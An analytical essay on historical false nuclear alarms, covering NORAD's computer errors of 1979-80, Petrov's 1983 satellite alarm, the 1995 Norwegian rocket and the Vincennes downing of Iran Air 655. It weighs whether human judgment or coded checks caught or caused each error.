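The sources differ on several points. Hart and Goldwater begin their timeline a minute later and say SAC telephoned NORAD as soon as the number of missiles jumped, a call that no other account mentions. Brown's memo omits the order to stop engines. Hart and Goldwater also say the Pacific aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, but the table puts the takeoff three minutes before the confirmation. Both would be right if 02:51 was the time of the order to take off.

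Brown attributed that launch to the threat assessment conference, which routinely triggered such precautions, but a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated after Carter had read it attributed the launch to the missile indications themselves. According to the fact sheet, the president's airborne command post had meanwhile taxied into position for take-off in Maryland. By then the submarine missiles had vanished from the Pentagon's screens, and the senior watch officer told the crew to hold.

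The fault returned three days later. NORAD had put its computers back into their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the error and trace it. In the afternoon, SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles. Within seconds, the Pentagon's display showed 6 and the one in Maryland showed 2,020. SAC again sent its crews to start engines. This time the Pentagon opened only a display conference, and NORAD ended the matter within about four minutes of the first display. The false numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes, and SAC stood its crews down three minutes after they stopped.

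Hart and Goldwater say the alarm began at 3:38 pm. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD talking paper, puts the start eleven minutes later if its times are in Greenwich time. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House document that Odom wrote the same day, confirms that the alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference. GAO was therefore probably wrong to list one for that date.

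The circuit does not fully explain the false warnings either. Podvig notes that random 2s do not account for the false counts of 9,000 missiles on 28 May or 6 missiles on 6 June. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter marked the sentence with an exclamation mark.

### Three reasons for disbelief

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that every command post had concluded within minutes on 3 June that the data were wrong. They gave three reasons:

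- No sensor had detected a missile.
- The numbers did not follow the sequence that a real launch would produce.
- Different command posts were receiving very different numbers.

The first reason was available immediately. According to Brown, the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's totals, so the duty officers knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false. The other two took a little longer because they depended on watching the numbers change and comparing information by telephone. Rejecting a report that 220 missiles had all landed required no comparison, because nothing had been destroyed.

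In November 1979 the second and third reasons would have been little help. The attack on the screens came from software written to simulate one, and Forden contrasts its recognisable pattern with the jumble of June 1980. It also appeared at SAC and the Pentagon at the same moment. Their displays agreed because both received the data from NORAD's computer, so an officer who checked only for consistency would have found nothing wrong. The simulation was exposed because the satellites and radars showed no attack. Brown mentioned "other anomalies" without naming them, so the simulation may not have been perfect, but in all the anomalies he did describe, other sources failed to confirm the attack.

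A program that judged only whether an attack looked realistic would have rejected the alarms of June 1980 but accepted the one of November 1979. A program that compared NORAD's totals with the direct sensor feeds could have rejected all of them, and faster than the officers did. It would have had to run somewhere it could use those feeds, such as SAC or the Pentagon. In November the simulation was inside NORAD's own computer system, so a check that drew its data from that system might have examined simulated sensor readings and found nothing wrong.

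### The software trap

These incidents include one real test of a coded check. After 3 June, NORAD's programmers installed what Budura's paper calls a "software trap". Brown described it both as a modification that would detect a repeat of the error and alert the system, and as an automatic interrupt meant to stop false data going out. When the error recurred on 6 June, the trap did not detect it in time. The false totals reached SAC, the Pentagon and Maryland, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

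Brown did not explain why the trap failed. It was at most three days old, and the people who wrote it had only one example of a fault that nobody had yet located. The fact sheet written the day after the first alarm still listed the cause as undetermined. A test written to catch a repeat of one error can easily miss a variant of it, and the numbers on 6 June differed from those of 3 June. The failure shows how badly a hurried patch can perform, but it is much weaker evidence about a check that engineers have had time to design and test. Still, false alarms tend to prompt hurried patches, and NORAD relied on this one while deliberately running the configuration that had produced the fault.

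NORAD later went further, first switching to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. The backup sent every command post the same information but gave NORAD fewer displays for assessing an attack in detail. In August, the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980) described the main missile warning computer as still suspended from its primary role. The command posts also kept a voice line permanently open, so an officer who knew a display was false could tell the others at once.

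Hart and Goldwater list the permanent repairs. The message that tested the lines no longer had a field for missiles, so a stray digit could not turn it into an attack warning. If a message containing missile numbers went out, an alarm would sound at NORAD, where a new display showed what the other posts were receiving. New programs traced each message through the equipment to check that the output matched the input. GAO expected the changes to the messages and to error checking to prevent a repeat of the June 1980 false warnings. It also reported that NORAD had built a separate site for testing software, the kind of site it had failed to get money for before November 1979.

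Of these measures, the new message format is the most dependable, because it does not have to detect anything. With the old format, a single faulty circuit could produce a plausible attack report. The National Security Archive cites Blair's finding that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not trigger alert measures. This is consistent with the repairs having worked, but it does not show which of them mattered.

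### Did the human part work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked on 3 and 6 June. The electronics had produced erroneous information, but "the human part correctly evaluated it and prevented any irrevocable reaction". Brown took a similar view of the human part. He had found the warning system fundamentally sound in November, but in June he told Carter that the new incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and that he was strengthening the human safeguards. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

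Podvig reads the same documents and is much less impressed. The operators had satellite and radar data showing no attack, yet they gave great weight to a screen of random numbers. He sees no need for a display conference on either day. He finds the threat assessment conference even harder to explain, because the Pentagon convened it nine minutes after NORAD had assessed the information as false. Hart and Goldwater explain it as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, which Podvig calls "way too generous". Budura's paper supports him, since it seems to put the last of the false displays at about 02:43, six minutes before the upgrade. If the aim was to calm things down, the conference was a poor choice, because it caused an aircraft to take off.

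Hart and Goldwater based their verdict on whether anyone had taken an irreversible step, and nobody had. Podvig instead considered whether the officers' disbelief changed what they did, and for half an hour it changed rather little. The officers seem to have known that the displays were unreliable but kept following procedures written for an attack. Podvig suggests that a checklist option for not trusting the equipment might have helped. He also thinks that procedures based on the assumption that the Soviets could attack at any minute will shape the judgment of the people who follow them. He sees Hart and Goldwater's own concern, that stray data might come just before a real attack, as an example of that assumption.

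SAC's conduct is the clearest case of a person carrying out a crude rule much as a program would have done. Its duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on *any* indication of attack, so the order did not depend on whether the sensors had detected missiles. This small precaution was defensible on 3 June, but much less so on 6 June, when NORAD was trying to make the fault recur and a display of 2,000 missiles was roughly what a successful attempt would produce. Podvig wonders why nobody thought twice before sounding the alarm that day, and sees no justification for keeping crews in their aircraft for thirteen minutes after the conference had ended.

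Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officials were too reassured by the outcome. If a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of the alarms, or if relations had been extremely tense, nervous officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. He says that by blaming a 46-cent chip or a misplaced tape, the Pentagon avoided asking why it had designed a system in which either could raise an alarm. Nobody can test what officers would have done in a crisis, but the missile-test scenario is plausible because the satellites would have detected real launches, removing the officers' best reason to doubt the alarm.

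After June, the military changed SAC's rule so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with the data arriving directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. In Budura's version, SAC would wait until NORAD reported medium or high confidence or the direct feeds showed an attack. Such a rule would have kept the crews in their barracks on 3 June, since NORAD had no confidence in the warning and the direct feeds showed no attack when the alarm sounded. It would also make SAC slower to react if an enemy disabled the sensors first.

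## The Petrov alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

In 1979 and 1980, American officers could compare a false display with satellites and radars that were working properly. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had a harder problem on the night of 26 September 1983 because the satellite data themselves were wrong. He was in command at Serpukhov-15, the control centre near Moscow for the Soviet early-warning satellites, when its computer reported a missile launch in the United States and then four more. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. The software had let the alarm through, but it is much less certain that Soviet leaders would then have fired their missiles, as many people assume when they call Petrov the man who saved the world.

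### Sunlight on high clouds

The satellites belonged to a system called Oko, an old Russian word for "eye". Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, explains that their sensors could detect a burning rocket motor against space but not against the Earth's surface. The designers therefore chose elongated orbits from which a satellite viewed the American missile fields almost edge-on, with space behind them. Each satellite was in the right position for only about six hours a day. Four could give continuous coverage, but the full design had nine, so that several would watch the same fields at once and sunlight would be unlikely to blind them all. Seven were operating in September 1983.

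The edge-on view also reduced glare from clouds, because light from the missile fields travelled a long way through the atmosphere, which absorbed much of the sunlight the clouds reflected. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstruct how this protection probably failed. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, high above northern Europe, where it was night. A straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have reached the sun. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that clouds acted as mirrors and reflected far more light towards the sensor. If the clouds were high, less air lay in the way to absorb it. As different clouds caught the light, the computer reported one launch after another.

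Forden and his co-authors call this a guess, since they did not know whether there were high clouds over Montana that day. But it fits the findings of a Soviet commission that investigated at the time. According to Podvig, the commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting.

The London think tank Chatham House, relying mainly on interviews with Petrov, reports that he checked other Oko satellites and found matching readings. But a reflection that depended on one satellite's position should not have appeared in another's data. Either the detail is mistaken or something the satellites shared, such as the software, made their readings match. In the second case, the match came from a common-cause failure and gave Petrov no evidence about whether the alarm was real.

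### What Petrov had to go on

Petrov described the alarm in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. A siren sounded and the word "launch" appeared on a large red screen. A minute later the computer reported a second missile, then a third, fourth and fifth, and the message changed from "launch" to "missile strike". The computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating.

Oko's designers were proud that computers, not people, assessed possible attacks. By Petrov's count, a target had to pass 28 or 29 automated plausibility checks before the system reported an attack. The South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* puts the number above 30. In 1983, reflected sunlight passed them all and was reported as an American attack. If the checks all examined the same infrared signal, having so many added less protection, because a reflection bright enough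 to pass the first might well pass the rest.

Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. The visual picture from the satellites, which the system's operators used as an auxiliary channel, did not confirm a launch. If the view was clear, the absence of missiles was good evidence against an attack. However, Chatham House reports that poor weather made a visual check impossible, in which case the picture was no evidence either way. The "satellite radar operators" who saw no missiles, according to the BBC article, were probably the people watching this picture. Petrov's instructions were to base his decision on the computer's readings and treat these observers as a support service.

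Several accounts add that the ground radars showed nothing, which was weak evidence of a false alarm so early in the alert, though Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) gives it as one of Petrov's own reasons. An intercontinental missile takes about thirty minutes to arrive, and Forden and colleagues write that the radars could give at most fifteen minutes' warning, because they detected warheads only after these rose above the horizon. Petrov decided less than five minutes after the alert began, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, when the radars would have shown nothing even if the attack had been real. The Soviet Union had built over-the-horizon radars to detect launches on American territory, but Podvig found that they never played a significant role.

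Petrov gave his reasons in interviews years later, and some may have occurred to him only afterwards. A programmer could have anticipated some of his reasons more easily than others.

| Reason to doubt the alarm | Could a programmer have coded it in advance? | Value when Petrov decided |
|---|---|---|
| Only five missiles | Yes, as a minimum number | Depends on how an enemy might begin a war |
| All from one base | Yes | Similar, and overlaps with the first reason |
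| No visual confirmation | Yes, if software could interpret the picture | Good if the view was clear, otherwise none |
| No radar confirmation | Yes | Almost none so early |
| Oko was new and unreliable | Partly, by giving its reports less weight | Considerable |
| A surprise attack was unlikely | Partly, as a base rate that someone keeps up to date | Considerable, but open to dispute in 1983 |
| The reliability rating was too high | Not easily | Possibly high |

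Anyone in Petrov's position would have known that the system was unreliable. The military had accepted Oko for service only the previous year, after many satellite failures. The likelihood of a real attack was harder to judge. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack on their command system. Chatham House suggests that the tension made the warning more believable. But according to Podvig, Soviet officers expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war, and Petrov still thought a surprise attack was unlikely.

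The last reason in the table is the best evidence for human judgment. Petrov was a software engineer and deputy head of the department responsible for the system's combat algorithms, and he had spent weeks debugging its main computer. In Chatham House's account, he first doubted the alarm because of its top rating, since in those conditions the system "technically could not give the highest degree of reliability". He was judging the software's rating of its own data, using knowledge about the software that nobody had written into it. Its designers could have added a rule that treats an impossibly high rating as a fault, but if they had understood the rating's limits that well, they would probably have corrected the rating itself.

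This kind of judgment depends on having the right person on duty. Petrov was covering for a sick colleague that night. He believed he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that any of the others would have raised the alarm. He may have underestimated them, judging by a malfunction in the mid-1970s that Podvig describes. It sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognised the order as an error, although they were run by the kind of professional soldiers Petrov expected to follow instructions. The comparison is loose because this was an order to prepare, not a report of an attack. Nearly the whole force would also have ignored the order if it had been genuine.

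Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50 and said he had never been sure. If he believed that at the time, he was choosing which mistake he preferred to risk rather than recognising the alarm as false. He told the BBC he knew that nobody would be able to correct any mistake he made, which is a reason to set a high threshold for confirming an attack. In signal detection theory, this is a choice of criterion, and designers could have given a program the same one. His doubt about the reliability rating, by contrast, improved his ability to tell a real attack from a false alarm.

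### Nobody starts a war with five missiles

The computer rated five launches as more serious than one, so it upgraded the warning. Petrov concluded that five were too few for a real attack, because he had heard in many briefings that an American attack would be massive. He was applying an official Soviet assumption about American plans, which a programmer could have written as a single line of code.

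The rule's value depends on how likely a real attack is to begin with only a few missiles. In the crisis example used earlier, the chance of attack after an alarm is 91%. Suppose nearly all false alarms show only a few missiles, but only one real attack in twenty would begin that way. The chance of attack after an alarm showing five missiles is then 33%. If half of all real attacks would begin with only a few missiles, the chance is 83%.

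The rule also works only after enough time has passed for hundreds of missiles to appear. An enormous attack might begin with a single launch on the screen, followed by a few more, so an officer who saw five missiles and applied the rule in the first minute could dismiss a real attack.

Petrov's rule would dismiss some real attacks, because not all of them would begin with hundreds of launches. A small strike could aim to kill the leadership and destroy the main command posts. The Soviet Union took this possibility seriously enough to build Perimeter, a communication system whose rockets could carry a launch order directly to missile silos if the normal links failed. An enemy could also begin with a single nuclear explosion at high altitude to blind the warning radars before the main attack, as Russian officers feared in 1995.

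The rule was safer at Petrov's desk than it would have been elsewhere. Oko watched the missile fields in the United States and, as Podvig explains, its designers had deliberately excluded submarine-launched missiles. An enemy planning a quick blow against Moscow or a blinding explosion would probably have launched from a submarine close to the Soviet Union, and Oko would not have detected the launch. Five missiles from a base in Montana, half an hour's flight away, would have been a strange way to begin either attack. An officer watching a radar on the northern coast could not have relied on the same rule.

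Wrongly dismissing five missiles also does less harm to a country that intends to retaliate only after it has been hit. Most of its forces would survive, and its leaders could still respond. If the five missiles destroyed those leaders or their communications, the mistake would be much worse.

### Whether Petrov prevented a war

The BBC article states that Soviet protocol called for a nuclear response to an attack and that retaliation would have been almost certain. It reports that Petrov decided not to pass the warning to his superiors, but also describes him telephoning the duty officer at army headquarters to report a malfunction. He could not have withheld the alarm, because it had already gone up the chain of command automatically before he called. According to Podvig, it had apparently reached the General Staff.

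Blair believed that Soviet leaders who were told of an attack and had only a few minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig disagrees, arguing in a 2022 post for his research website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, that Petrov made a brave and correct decision but did not prevent a war, and never claimed to have done so. At least three command centres above Petrov's could each assess the alarm, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised it as false. Even if none had, he argues, the most drastic step the leaders could have taken was to issue the preliminary command, which made a launch order possible but did not launch anything.

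The higher command centres had some practice in handling false alarms. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East was showing a senior party official how the system worked. He ran the main computer in training mode without telling anyone, and every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, received a simulated Chinese attack as a real one. The command centre of the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles were due to land. In March 1979, the system registered calibration data on an American missile's path as a real attack. Neither error started the procedure for a retaliatory launch. Podvig adds that alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly. This supports his view that the chain of command could cope without someone like Petrov at the bottom, although the margin in 1978 was narrow.

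In 1983 the higher centres would also soon have had better evidence than Petrov did. If the attack had been real, the radars should have begun to detect warheads about fifteen minutes after launch. If they detected none, that would have been strong evidence against an attack, and it would have come about fifteen minutes before the warheads were due to land.

Podvig also argues that the Soviet Union would have waited for nuclear explosions before firing. Much of his evidence comes from Gennady Khromov, who worked on strategic weapons at the Soviet Military Industrial Commission and handwrote comments in his copy of a book Podvig had edited. Podvig translates two of these comments in a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019). In one, Khromov explains that *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, which Western writers often translate as "launch on warning", meant launching while under attack, and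 that no order to fire could go out until some warheads had exploded. Some of the Western belief in a Soviet policy of launch on warning may therefore come from a mistranslation.

Soviet spending supports the same conclusion. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union began a very expensive programme to harden its missiles, including their electronics, against nuclear blasts. One missile, the R-36M2, got a black coating that apparently helped it fly through a mushroom cloud. A government that expected to fire before the first explosion would have needed such missiles less, though it might have wanted them as insurance.

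This is better evidence than the BBC offers for its claim about protocol, but it rests heavily on one well-informed official. FAS takes the opposite view of Soviet policy. Podvig has also changed his emphasis. In 2000 he and two co-authors called the incident "all but disastrous". In the 2022 post he is certain that someone would have caught the error, but he concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the attack.

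Blair's argument was about how frightened leaders behave, while Podvig's is mostly about procedures and equipment. Frightened leaders can break procedures, but Podvig told a reader of the 2019 post that a Soviet leader could not have skipped the preliminary command and ordered an immediate launch. On this evidence, a Soviet launch that night was very unlikely, whatever Petrov had reported.

A confirmed alarm could still have made the situation more dangerous, a risk that Petrov's report reduced. Podvig notes that the threshold for the preliminary command was not especially high because it was not a launch order. If the leaders had issued it, Soviet forces would have been ready to fire when both governments already feared an attack, and another error might have done more harm.

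The Soviet military did not reward Petrov. His superiors praised him at first, but then investigators pressed him about his failure to keep proper notes during the alarm, and he received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook. He believed they were looking for a scapegoat. He said in 2004 that if they had decorated him, someone would have had to take the blame for the system's failure. The defence minister reportedly had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer.

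### A second viewing angle

After the false alarm, engineers rewrote the software to filter out reflections more effectively. In 1984 the Soviet Union also stationed a satellite at a fixed point above the equator, over the Atlantic. It viewed the American missile fields at the same shallow angle as the older satellites, but from a different direction. Forden and colleagues conclude that at least one of the two views would always be free of reflections.

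The new satellite may not have been a response to the alarm. According to Podvig's history, the Soviet Union had registered that position in 1981 for a later generation of satellites, and a satellite there also kept the system working when others failed. The new satellite was still useful for checking alarms, because a program could now reject a launch that appeared from one direction but not from the other. But both satellites used the same kind of infrared sensor, so their agreement could not corroborate a launch as well as radar could. A software error might also have affected both.

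### What Russian doctrine now allows

If Podvig is right about 1983, the main protection against a false alarm was the willingness to wait. Russia's published doctrine no longer commits the country to waiting, given its 2020 and 2024 clauses on "reliable data" of an attack. Neither clause defines reliable data. The 2024 clause on aircraft and other weapons requires a "massive launch (take-off)", but the 2020 clause on ballistic missiles sets no minimum, so it has no equivalent of Petrov's rule about five missiles.

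Podvig doubts that the procedures behind the text have changed and suspects that the text may be meant to make an attacker less certain of the outcome. By contrast, Dvorkin (2015), a retired general who once headed a Defence Ministry research institute, saw no reason to think that current strategies had abandoned launch on warning.

The state of Russia's satellites makes Podvig's doubts more plausible. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Blog archive*, Russia had lost all its early-warning satellites by February 2015. It had four of a new type in January 2024 and apparently three in March 2025. In December 2025 the satellite part of the system was "not in good shape", though a post a few days later suggested it might not be dead yet. Without satellites, Russia would have to rely on radars, which detect a missile from the United States about halfway through its flight. Leaders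 who wanted to launch on warning would then have very little time to reject a false alarm.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. A Russian warning radar at Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, detected it. The rocket was real, unlike the missiles reported in Petrov's alarm, so the Russians had to work out what it was and where it was going, as American officers had done with the Soviet missiles fired from the Kuril Islands in 1980.

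Norway's foreign ministry had announced the launch in a letter to neighbouring countries, including Russia, on 21 December. The letter gave the launch site, the areas where parts of the rocket would fall and a launch window of 15 January to 10 February, but no exact time because the launch depended on the weather. It did not reach the people who needed it. Chatham House cites one claim that Russia's foreign ministry failed to pass it on and another, from a US senator, that it was lost in the post. Podvig considers it most likely that the radar operators, and perhaps the early-warning command centre, never received it. Norway later changed its notification procedures.

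According to the Nuclear Museum, the scientists had launched 607 rockets since 1962, but this one, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was much larger. It was about the size of a Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile. Wright (2015), in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, reports that the radar data seemed to show a Trident. Anatoly Sokolov, a general in the Russian warning system, says in the EurAsian Times' *“5 Minutes” To Nuclear Attack!* that civilian and nuclear missiles look practically the same early in flight. He added that the rocket could have travelled 3,500 kilometres on a different trajectory, far enough to reach Moscow.

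Accounts differ on whether computers or people made the mistake, and no published record settles the question. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that the computers had classified the rocket as a combat missile and activated the alert automatically. Chatham House instead attributes the error to the human operators, who were working without Norway's letter. Sokov's account would make this another case of software misclassifying an event, while Chatham House's would mean that people accepted a false trigger.

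The rocket climbed steeply to about 1,500 kilometres, which suggested to some Russian officers that a surprise attack was starting. In 2014, *Krasnaya Zvezda*, the Russian army's newspaper, described the fear that a Trident on such a path could explode at high altitude and temporarily disable the warning radars, allowing a larger attack to follow unseen. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a commander reportedly mistook the rocket's separating stages for several warheads.

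Forden writes that in three of the four major false alarms he studied, including this one, officials decided not to respond when satellites showed no sign of a massive attack. The Oko satellites were watching the American missile fields at the time, and it was reassuring that they showed no large attack from the United States. But they could not detect submarine launches, so they could not show whether this rocket was a Trident. They also could not rule out a blinding attack, because the enemy would presumably fire its other missiles only after the first explosion.

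Officers at the warning station told the newspaper *Izvestia* in 1997 that they had quickly resolved the 1995 alarm. They saw no need for extraordinary action because the Norwegian rocket was heading for Spitsbergen, a Norwegian island far to the north. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects this account and several others. Sokov wrote that the alert lasted only minutes and reportedly never reached the crews at the missile bases. According to *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, people present at the time said the crisis lasted about half an hour.

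### Yeltsin's briefcase

The rocket became famous because President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his "black suitcase" for the first time. He said he had contacted the defence minister and the generals and followed the rocket's path from beginning to end. The suitcase, called Cheget, is the terminal through which a Russian president would help to issue the preliminary command. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, later called the episode "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age".

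NTI's *When Yeltsin Reached for the Nuclear Briefcase* says that Yeltsin did not believe the attack was real and decided to stand down. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control advocate, wrote in 2013 that Yeltsin's senior officers were believed to have advised him to launch and that he concluded the radars were wrong. Yeltsin's own statement mentions neither the advice nor the disbelief. The radars weren't wrong, since they had detected a real rocket.

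Podvig doubts that the briefcase was in use that day. No independent source with knowledge of the system has confirmed it, and he cites a 2014 message from Blair as some evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the next day. In an earlier PONARS Eurasia memo, *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, Podvig wrote that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command. By 2020 he thought it had probably got no further than the command centre of the early-warning army, and he rated the danger at three out of ten.

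Several people had reasons to exaggerate the alarm. The war in Chechnya was damaging Russia's reputation as a military power, and the Moscow newspaper *Kommersant* suggested two days after the launch that the rocket had given Yeltsin a convenient way to remind the world of his nuclear weapons. The forces that ran the warning system were also trying to keep control of it, and the alarm made them look useful. Yeltsin's remark that somebody had perhaps decided to test Russia, quoted in the title of the BBC's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026), may have served the same purpose. In the first public report, the Russian news agency Interfax said that missile defences had shot the rocket down, although there were none in the region. It withdrew the story about an hour later.

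These motives do not prove that the scene was staged. Yeltsin's claim is direct testimony, while the evidence against it is partly second-hand. But he had an obvious political interest in the story, and even if he used the terminal, nobody has reported that the leaders issued a preliminary command. Dvorkin, who was running his research institute at the time, said in 1998 that the alarm had posed no danger, "none at all". As a serving official he had an interest in saying so, but the known facts fit his view better than Pry's.

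### How much of this was human judgment?

The Russian military insisted afterwards that the command system had worked as intended and stopped the alarm at the right time. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether a person's disbelief stopped it. A computer calculates a rocket's path from radar measurements of its position and speed. Once the computer showed that the rocket was heading for Spitsbergen, an officer could dismiss the alarm by reading the result off a screen. A program could have done the same with a rule to dismiss alarms for missiles that would land outside Russia.

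That rule alone could not have dismissed the fear of a blinding attack, because a warhead meant to explode in flight need not be on course to land in Russia. A program would have needed a second rule, such as one calculating how close the rocket would pass to the radars. According to *Nezavisimaya Gazeta*, another Moscow newspaper, the military did reason this way, again mostly from geometry, reporting that the rocket was not approaching Russian territory and so could not blind the warning system.

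A database of announced launches might have prevented the alarm if someone had entered Norway's letter. The program would have had to compare the launch site and trajectory as well as the date. If it had checked only the region and the four-week launch period, it could also have dismissed a real missile fired from a submarine nearby during that time.

Human judgment could still have contributed by taking into account how unlikely an attack was. Relations were good, and in 1994 Russia and the United States had agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other. An officer who knew this had reason to look for an innocent explanation, and *Trud*, another Russian newspaper, later wrote that everyone involved had enough sense and time to sort the matter out. But the officers quoted in *Izvestia* gave the trajectory as their reason, not the state of relations. Popular accounts credit only Yeltsin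 with disbelieving the alarm, and if officials first opened the briefcase for him on 26 January, the rocket had already fallen into the sea the day before.

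## When operators expect an attack and accept a false signal

People have also believed false signals and fired, usually when they already expected trouble. Most of these cases come from conventional conflict, where a crew may have minutes or seconds to identify an aircraft. Popular accounts of Petrov and NORAD leave out these cases, which show how human judgment fails at much the same task.

### Iran Air Flight 655

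On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. Iranian airlines shared that airport with the military. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to join the battle. Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

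Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, which appears in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He could compare the crew's memories with tapes from Aegis, the combat system that connected the ship's radar, computers and missiles. The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily to 13,500 feet, where the missiles hit it. They also show that its transponder, a radio that replies automatically to radar signals, replied only in Mode III, with the code 6760. Both civil and military aircraft use Mode III.

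Early in the flight, one of the ship's operators announced a Mode II code, 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, but Aegis never recorded a Mode II code for the airliner. He had probably picked up another aircraft. His panel received replies only from a range that he had to adjust by hand, and he left it set to the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. A military aircraft on the ground there could have replied, and atmospheric conditions that day could have carried its signal unusually far.

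According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the officer coordinating air defence looked for an innocent explanation by having a sailor check the published flight schedule. The sailor found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones and the airliner had left 27 minutes late.

Twenty to thirty seconds before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was losing altitude, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence passed the report on without checking the console in front of him, and later testified that he "had no reason to doubt them". Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but the inquiry could not establish whether they had concluded this independently.

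Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and forty seconds. He had told his superiors he would fire at 20 miles, but he let the aircraft come closer, apparently because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. He turned the firing key less than two minutes later.

### Scenario fulfilment

The differences between the tapes and the testimony puzzled Fogarty, so he asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. With their advice, he concluded that the petty officer had probably distorted the data unconsciously to fit an attack he already expected. The inquiry called this "scenario fulfillment".

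The crew had good reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and its fighters had flown during a sea battle in April. American intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly hit another American ship, USS Stark, and Washington had then stressed to commanders that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. In signal detection terms, this miss had led the Navy to lower its criterion.

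Scenario fulfilment is a plausible diagnosis, but the specialists arrived after the hearings had closed. The inquiry also offers a simpler explanation for the reported descent. The petty officer may have read out the aircraft's range, which was falling, while his listeners thought the numbers were altitudes. Another crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The aircraft passed through that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell into the sea. Expectation better explains why nobody challenged the reports.

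It may also explain why weak evidence seemed strong. Rogers recalled sixteen indications that the aircraft was hostile, and many of them fitted an airliner just as well:

- It did not answer warnings. But a Navy briefing had told crews that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military distress frequency, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the civilian one.
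- It was more than three miles from the centre of its air corridor. The corridor was 20 miles wide.
- Its speed was increasing. It reached about 385 knots, slightly above an Airbus's normal climbing speed and within the range at which Iranian F-14s patrolled.

Evidence like this has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so more of it should hardly change anyone's mind. The military code and the descent would have been much more informative, but both were wrong.

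Even a real F-14 would probably not have been attacking. F-14s had patrolled from Bandar Abbas on each of the previous eight days, and American ships had challenged Iranian military aircraft 125 times in the preceding month. Iran's last confirmed air attack on shipping had been in February. The gun battle made an attack more likely than on those days, but the crew still needed to ask both whether the aircraft was an F-14 and whether it was attacking.

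Someone on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, considered the aircraft no threat, partly because F-14s had limited ability to attack ships and the aircraft was not emitting radar. Other sailors on the Sides recognised it as a "Haj flight", their nickname for this service, but the officer they say they told did not remember hearing it. Neither judgment seems to have reached Rogers. One of his own officers suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the remark.

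Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the crew would still have assumed the unidentified aircraft was hostile. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe says that Rogers "never received the clear evidence" he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the battle.

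Crowe's argument and the Navy's written instructions both put the burden of proof on the airliner. The instructions required crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Crist ordered that rule corrected after the shootdown. A program that followed the original rule would have started with the same assumption as the crew.

The crew's version also persisted after the shootdown. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Fogarty's findings with Crowe's first public account, which wrongly described the aircraft as diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its corridor.

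### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

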